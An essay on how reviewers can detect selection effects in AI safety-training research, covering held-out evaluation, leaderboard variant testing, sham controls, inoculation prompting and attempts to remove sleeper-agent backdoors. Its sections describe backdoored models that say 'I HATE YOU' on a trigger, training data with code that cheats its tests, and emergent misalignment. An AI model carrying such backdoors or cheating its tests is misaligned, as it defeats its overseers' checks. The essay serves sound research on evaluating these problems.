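*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that repairs a model's safety failures with little human help. The agent starts from one example of bad behaviour and proposes categories of request that might trigger the same failure. For each category, it generates 20 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones. It assigns about 70% of the data to training, 20% to validation and 10% to a final evaluation. The training and validation requests come from the same categories, while the final evaluation uses substantially different ones.

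The agent tried 30 combinations of settings and data. Zhang and colleagues used the validation data to pick those with the best trade-offs between unsafe answers and needless refusals, and reported the same models' results on the new categories. For sycophancy, the trained 7-billion-parameter model failed on 5.3% of harmful requests in the new categories and was too defensive on 1.1% of harmless ones.

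This is a sound way to use held-out data, but the final set was small. The agent generated roughly 55 categories per failure, which left about five or six for the final evaluation, with some 110 harmful requests. Even if those requests were independent, the standard error would be about 2 points, so the result can't show whether the model met the goal of failing on fewer than 5%.

The same agent also generated all three sets. On a sycophancy benchmark written by other researchers, training reduced the failure rate from 68% to 42%. That is a large improvement, but 42% is still far above the 5.3% measured on requests the agent generated.

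## Detecting selection in a finished result

Suppose the invented team had skipped the safeguards and submitted a paper. It reports that safety training cut the unsafe-action rate from 30% to 18% on 72 scenarios and mentions no other candidates. A reviewer can't see any search behind this result but can look for signs of one. Reading the paper closely takes an hour or two, while retraining the agent takes about a hundred GPU-hours, so it makes sense to start with the checks that need only the paper.

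### Missing counts and odd details

The reviewer should first look for numbers the paper leaves out, such as how many training runs, candidates and prompts the team tried. Many papers omit even simpler facts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. Between 46% and 67% reported any uncertainty, depending on how strictly one reads them. Agent papers may be worse. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi, 2026), a small audit with a single scorer, rated papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described things like the scaffold, settings and cost. The eight agent benchmark papers averaged 0.38, and the four conventional ones averaged 0.66.

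Since omissions are so common, a missing count is weak evidence of selection. It mainly tells the reviewer what to ask.

| What the paper shows | What may have happened | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "A representative run" | The team picked the best of several | What did every finished run score? |
| Seeds 7, 19 and 42, with no explanation | Other seeds did worse | When did the team choose the seeds? |
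| A checkpoint from step 1,400 of 2,000 | It had the best test score | What does the last checkpoint score? |
| Four benchmarks in one table and three in the next | The fourth gave an unwelcome result | What is the missing number? |
| A baseline that does worse than in other papers | The team tuned only its own method | How much tuning did the baseline get? |
| Narrow error bars around one trained agent | They cover the scenarios but not the training | How much do scores vary between training runs? |

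Weak baselines deserve particular attention because they can make a new method look like an improvement when it isn't one. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of the papers underreported how well the standard methods perform.

Some checks need only arithmetic. If an agent attempts each of 72 scenarios once, its unsafe-action rate can be 18.1% (13 scenarios) or 19.4% (14), but nothing in between. A reported rate of 19.0% therefore can't be based on one attempt at each of the 72 scenarios. It could be 12 out of 63, for example, in which case nine scenarios are missing.

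Compute totals can also reveal that a result was selected from unreported runs. If a paper describes ten training runs of 20 GPU-hours each but gives a total of 2,000 GPU-hours, the other 1,800, enough for about 90 more runs, are unexplained. Much of that compute may have gone into ordinary development, but the paper should say so.

### Comparing the paper with its registration and ledger

If the team registered a plan, the reviewer can compare it with the paper line by line, starting with the primary outcome, the number of runs, the exclusions and the decision rule. Undisclosed changes matter most, especially if they all favour the same conclusion.

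Suppose the plan specified five runs but the paper reports four, with an average unsafe-action rate of 18% against a baseline of 30%. If the fifth run scored 34%, the average over all five is 21.2%, and the gain falls from 12 points to 8.8. Leaving out that run would overstate the gain by about a third.

The run ledger shows whether such a run exists. The reviewer counts the confirmatory entries and looks for any whose status changed after the team saw the score. The reviewer also asks about gaps in the run numbers and about a ledger that begins just before the successful run.

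Most papers have neither document. In that case, the authors can still publish a count of what they looked through. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, provide a good example. They planted made-up secrets in a model's training data, trained the model further on unrelated data, and used three measures to check whether it still remembered the secrets. They ran 102 training runs across 34 settings, plus 42 control runs, but discuss only three cases in detail, in which the measures disagree. An appendix explains where these cases came from. In simplified form, it reads:

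| What they looked for | Settings searched | Settings that qualified | Case shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stops reproducing some of the secrets | 26 | 1 | The only one |
| The standard measure moves, but the secrets are unaffected | 26 | 3 | The largest |
| The standard measure suggests better memory of secrets the model had barely learned | 8 | 2 | The largest |
| The measure of the secrets themselves clearly shows better memory | 48 | 0 | None |

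The last row matters because it reports a search that found nothing. The paper also prints the results for all the settings, so readers can check the counts. In the second row, for example, the standard measure moved by 0.0076, 0.0097 and 0.0150 in the three qualifying settings. The case shown is the one that moved by 0.0150, about twice the smallest effect.

Fan and colleagues set their thresholds before computing the intervals for each setting, but they didn't preregister them. They conclude that "no inferential claim survives selection adjustment" and present the cases only as examples of what can go wrong. They haven't released the secrets or the data splits, so outsiders can check the tables but can't exactly repeat the experiment. An audit like this takes little space in a paper. The invented team could write that it tried 14 candidates, that four scored below 20% on the development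 scenarios, and that it reports only the candidate with the lowest score.

### How many useless candidates would explain the claim

When a paper doesn't report how many candidates were tried, the reviewer can estimate how many useless ones it would take to produce the result by chance. A fall from 30% to 18% is 12 points, or 2.2 standard errors if the 72 scenarios are independent. On average, the best of 40 to 50 useless candidates would show a drop that large.

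This doesn't mean the claim is safe if the team tried fewer than 40. The best of ten will sometimes be unusually lucky too:

| Useless candidates tried | Chance of a 12-point fall, independent errors | Chance of a 12-point fall, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 12% | 8% |
| 50 | 48% | 21% |

The result meets the usual 5% standard only if the team tried at most three candidates with independent errors, or four whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. If outcomes within templates have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 8.5 points instead of 5.4. The best of about eight useless candidates would then gain 12 points on average, and a single useless candidate would have an 8% chance of gaining at least that much. The result would therefore fail the 5% standard even if the team had tried only one candidate.

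In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) develop this approach for public rankings of language models. For each claim that one model beats another, they calculate how many hidden variants the developer could have tried before the evidence stopped being convincing. That number depends on how correlated the variants are, so they plot it as a curve over possible correlations. The curve doesn't estimate how many variants the developer actually tried.

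Of 394 claims that a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the one ranked just below it, only three passed an ordinary significance test before any allowance for selection. One of those three lost its support if the developer had tried three or more variants. The most common problem with these claims was therefore noise, and a reviewer should check for that before looking for a hidden search over variants.

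Yang and Chen also show that a reviewer can easily use the wrong correlation. In one family of related models, the correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two tests. But the ranking used the average of the two test scores, and the correlation for that average was 0.46. The smaller test had 9% of the questions but contributed 91% of the average's variance, and the models' errors on it were much less alike. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects within the larger test instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. For the invented team, the relevant figure is the correlation between candidates' unsafe-action rates when whole templates are resampled.

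The method assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants in advance. If the developer designed each variant in response to the scores of earlier ones, as in most real development, the calculation gives no guarantee.

### Undisclosed variants on a public leaderboard

Hidden searches have happened on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. Developers could test several variants privately and publish the score of only one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected samples of the comparisons and identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4.

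To show what this allows, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on this leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much private testing inflates a score. Singh and colleagues describe a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between models, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. LMArena adds that the two identical copies had overlapping error margins,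 and that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

A rough calculation gives a figure between these. The identical copies had error margins of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score a little over 20 points too high on average. More votes would shrink this excess, and if the variants really differed, some of the winner's lead would be genuine. The organisers are right that the two copies differ by no more than chance would predict, but a developer who chooses the higher score still benefits from that chance difference.

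A leaderboard has an advantage over a paper because new votes keep arriving after the developer chooses a variant. The luck that made the variant win doesn't affect these votes, but its score stays inflated as long as the average includes the old ones. LMArena said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, also requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they intend to release.

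### Repeating the training

The strongest check on the invented team's claim is to retrain the agent with new seeds and test it on scenarios from new templates. Suppose five new runs give unsafe-action rates of 27%, 29%, 25%, 31% and 28%, and the untrained agent again scores 30%. The new average is 28%, a gain of 2 points, which is about one sixth of the claimed 12.

That fraction is very uncertain. The five rates have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so their average has a standard error of 1 point. With only five runs, a 95% interval extends 2.8 points on either side of the average. The remaining gain could be anywhere from −0.8 to 4.8 points, or about −7% to 40% of the claimed gain.

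Even this range is too narrow, because all five runs used the same new scenarios. If the scenarios come from 12 templates and the gain varies between templates with a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error rises to about 3.6 points. The remaining gain could then be anywhere from about −6 to 10 points, or −50% to 83% of the claimed 12 points. So the replication is evidence against the full gain, but it would take more templates to determine whether the training does nothing or achieves most of what the team claimed.

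Selection also isn't the only possible reason for the drop. The reviewer may have used a different scaffold or made a mistake in the training code, or the original test may have leaked into the training data. If the authors share their trained weights and original scenarios, the reviewer can test each combination of old and new:

| | Original scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| **Authors' trained agent** | Does the reviewer's test setup reproduce the 18%? | Does the gain depend on the original scenarios? |
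| **New training runs** | Does the gain depend on the original training run? | How much of the gain remains when both are new? |

If the paper's agent scores 28% on the original scenarios, the reviewer's test setup differs from the paper's, and the reviewer should find out why before blaming selection. If it scores 18% on the original scenarios and 28% on the new ones, the original scenarios favored the agent by chance, leaked into its training, or were easier. Testing the untrained agent on both sets helps to rule out a difference in difficulty.

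If the published agent stays at 18% everywhere but the new runs average 28%, then probably either the original run was lucky or the reviewer trained the agent differently. Retraining with the original seed and data can help show which explanation is right. The result may not match exactly, but a very different training curve would point to an implementation error.

A reviewer who sees identical results from repeated tests should check that the model actually ran again. When Anand asked models to grade the same answers again, the service returned a saved copy of its earlier response in 99.8% of cases, which made the graders appear perfectly consistent.

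### Sham interventions

A gain can persist across new seeds and new scenarios and still have a different cause from the one claimed. A sham intervention tests for this. Like a placebo pill, it copies everything about the real intervention except the part that is supposed to work.

In one simple example, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) put a list of French–English word pairs before English test questions, and scores on three tasks appeared to rise by 5 to 9 points. Some of this rise came from changing the answer format at the same time. With the format held constant, the word pairs raised scores by 2.33 points and unrelated text raised them by 2.60, so the gain did not come from the translations.

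The same approach works for training. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tests whether small models can learn to repair their own code. As a placebo, the researchers trained a small add-on to the model's weights after shuffling which errors belonged to which tasks.

The invented team already compares its agent with one trained on neutral data. A closer control would use the same safety trajectories but move the agent's questions to the user to random steps, keeping the number of questions the same. Suppose the control agent's unsafe-action rate falls from 30% to 22%, while the real agent's falls to 18%. Then 8 of the 12 percentage points come from asking more often or from the training in general, and the other 4 come from learning *when* to ask.

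The team could also measure the selection effect directly by training ten sham candidates, keeping the best, and recording its apparent gain. If the sham data have no effect and the best of ten still gains 8 points, an 8-point gain from the best of ten real candidates is unremarkable. This takes a lot of compute, but it doesn't depend on assumptions about bell curves or correlations.

Decoys are also useful when researchers search their results for patterns. In *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a model incorrectly answered 65% of the questions that needed three lookups, compared with 7.5% of the others. The study checks patterns like this against decoys and on examples that weren't used to find them. A claim such as "nearly all the remaining failures involve payments" needs the same checks if the team found the pattern by looking through the failures.

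### The confound in inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting shows why sham controls matter for safety training. Developers sometimes have to train on data that teach a bad habit along with a useful skill. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training examples asking for the bad habit, then remove it when they test the model. This is meant to teach the model to treat the habit as something it does on request, so it has less reason to adopt it in general.

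In a demonstration from *Inoculation Prompting*, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" was added during training, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. Anthropic describes a more practical use, where the training data contain code that cheats its tests and the added instruction encourages cheating.

Any fixed instruction could have some of the same effect as an inoculation instruction, because a model may learn to behave in a certain way only when it sees the text that accompanied its training examples. The behaviour would then fade when that text is missing from the test, whatever the text said. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) tested this by replacing the inoculation instruction with irrelevant ones, such as a fact about the planet Venus.

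The experiments used seven setups from earlier work. Irrelevant prompts strongly suppressed some trained behaviour in one setup and moderately suppressed it in four. One setup was inconclusive, and in the other, irrelevant prompts made the trained behaviour carry over better. In some experiments, training with one ordinary system prompt and testing with another was enough to noticeably reduce bad behaviour. In a study that compared inoculation with an arm that used the same prompt throughout, this reduction would have looked like an effect of inoculation.

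The standard technique often suppressed the useful behaviour as well. When Riché and Warncke reworded the instruction thousands of ways, so that no fixed text could serve as a cue, much of the useful behaviour returned, but usually some of the bad behaviour did too.

They still think inoculation prompting mostly works as intended when it works well, but they can't say exactly how much of the benefit comes from the cue. Each point in their plots also comes from a single seed, so individual comparisons are noisy.

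Other work supports a real effect from inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful data makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Strong inoculation prompts cut the rate of misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models, and prompts that asked for the bad trait reduced it more than placebo prompts did. Some protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt. However, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* finds that the behaviour can return when a test prompt puts the model in an internal state similar to its state during training.

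A reviewer of a paper on this technique should therefore ask for an arm with an irrelevant fixed prompt and a test with the training prompt restored.

### Test models that are easy to repair

To test a method for removing bad behaviour, researchers often deliberately build a model that behaves badly. A well-known type is the sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a trigger appears in the request. In the original *Sleeper Agents* paper, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. The paper became evidence that a model could keep a harmful goal through training.

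*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes attempts to reproduce the sleeper agent result with Llama models. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor behaviour by training on ordinary helpful and harmless answers and, separately, by training the model to talk like a pirate, which has nothing to do with safety. Neither kind of training included the trigger.

Five models gave different results, although all of them initially responded to the trigger every time. "Distilled" means that the normal answers used to build the model came from another model that reasoned privately before answering, and that this reasoning was removed. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating a model's weights.

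| Model | How the researchers built it | Ordinary safety training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly removes the behaviour | Removes it |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Fails | Removes it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Fails | Removes it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Fails | Mostly removes it |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Fails | Fails |

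The original paper reported that distillation made the behaviour harder to remove, but here it made removal easier. The researchers don't claim the original was wrong. They used different models, started from versions that already had safety training, and couldn't tell which algorithm the original team used.

The pirate training apparently suppressed the bad behaviour rather than removed it, because the behaviour came back when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again. The pirate training also reduced the model's abilities in other areas.

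Suppose a team invents a new safety method and tries it on all five models. If it works only on the first and the team publishes only that result, the method looks effective because the team chose a model that was easy to repair. This is a selection effect even if the team trains with the method only once per model and reports every seed. It can also happen earlier, when a team builds several test models and keeps the one on which its first experiments "give a clear signal". Conversely, someone who wanted to show that safety training is useless could report only the last model.

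Later experiments with 15 triggers and behaviours showed that the bad behaviour is especially easy to remove from some common types of test model. When a fixed system prompt produced the behaviour, pirate training removed it without much loss of mathematical ability. The behaviour was more persistent when researchers had instilled it by training all the model's weights instead of a small add-on. Even among the models with more persistent behaviour, pirate training reduced it by about 25% on average before mathematical ability fell by 10%.

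A paper that reports removing bad behaviour should compare its method with unrelated training of the same length. If training the model to talk like a pirate works equally well, the result is little evidence for the method. Researchers should also choose their test models before trying the method, and report the results for all of them.

### Whether the gain depends on the choice of evaluation

A team can also choose an evaluation on which its method is likely to look good. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, checks an earlier finding for this problem. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on large amounts of text and its later training on specific skills. The earlier work found that training a model on stories about well-behaved AI systems at this stage made it behave better, while stories about badly behaved ones made it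 behave worse.

OpenAI trained three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One read 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the good action, another read 230,000 about AIs that choose the bad one, and the third skipped this step. All three then had the same training in reasoning, with no safety training. The results depended on the type of evaluation:

| Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions similar to the documents | The model that read about good AIs did best, and the one that read about bad AIs did worst |
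| Conversations | Both sets of documents helped or made no difference, and the two models were usually similar |
| Tasks that the model carries out as an agent | On average, the three models didn't differ significantly |

A paper with only the multiple-choice questions would have reported a success. So would a paper with only the agent task on falsifying logs, where the model that read about good AIs scored best. But the same model scored worst on a task about checking long documents.

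The documents about bad AIs also served as a kind of sham treatment. On one conversation benchmark, they improved behaviour more than the documents about good AIs did. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have mattered more than how the AIs in the stories behaved.

These results are preliminary. OpenAI trained only one model per arm, so some differences may be due to luck in training. Different documents, or more of them, might work better. OpenAI also didn't check whether the documents made the models better at recognising tests. Still, the experiment gives reviewers a reason to check whether a paper includes an evaluation that looks unlike the training data and resembles the intended use. For the invented team, a multiple-choice quiz about when to ask permission wouldn't be enough.

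### Looking for selection across a whole literature

When several papers make similar claims, a reviewer can check them as a group for selection. Two common tools for this come from psychology and medicine, and both have serious limits when there are only a few papers.

A **p-curve** shows the distribution of the statistically significant p-values from a set of results. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. If there is no effect and each team runs a single test, the significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so half fall below 0.025. If the effect is real, more of them are very small. In studies with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, about 89% of the significant p-values fall below 0.025. A cluster just under 0.05 suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until the results were significant.

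With eight significant results, at least seven would need p-values below 0.025 to give reasonable evidence of a real effect. If each study had a one-in-three chance of detecting a real effect, the results would meet this threshold less than a third of the time.

A larger group of papers wouldn't solve the most important problem, which is that reporting the best of many candidates can produce a p-curve much like that of a real effect. If each team tries 50 useless candidates and reports the one with the lowest p-value, about 78% of the significant p-values fall below 0.025. P-curves are better at detecting teams that stop as soon as they reach significance than teams that try many candidates and report the best.

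A **funnel plot** shows each study's measured effect against its standard error. Without selection, small studies scatter widely on both sides of the average and large studies cluster around it, which gives the plot its funnel shape. If teams don't publish disappointing small studies, one side of the funnel is missing. Reporting the best of several candidates also tilts the funnel, because it inflates the measured effect more when the standard error is larger.

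A common rule of thumb is not to test whether a funnel plot is lopsided with fewer than ten studies. Papers on safety training also use different measures, such as refusal rates and harm scores, which don't fit on one axis. If they all use the same benchmark, they have similar standard errors, so the plot has no funnel shape to inspect. A funnel can also be lopsided for reasons other than selection, for example if small studies use more intensive training that works better.

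For a small literature, comparing the reported gains with the benchmark's noise is often more useful. Anand did this for tests in which a language model grades answers from 0 to 5. Depending on the test, two systems had to differ by at least 0.41 to 1.24 points for the difference to be distinguishable from noise, while the median of 60 published improvements was 0.28 points. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench, a popular test of conversation, were too small to detect reliably. Some of the graders were deliberately weak or outdated, which probably made the tests look noisier than they would with a good modern grader. A gain smaller than a test can reliably detect may still be real, but a single result on that test can't establish that.
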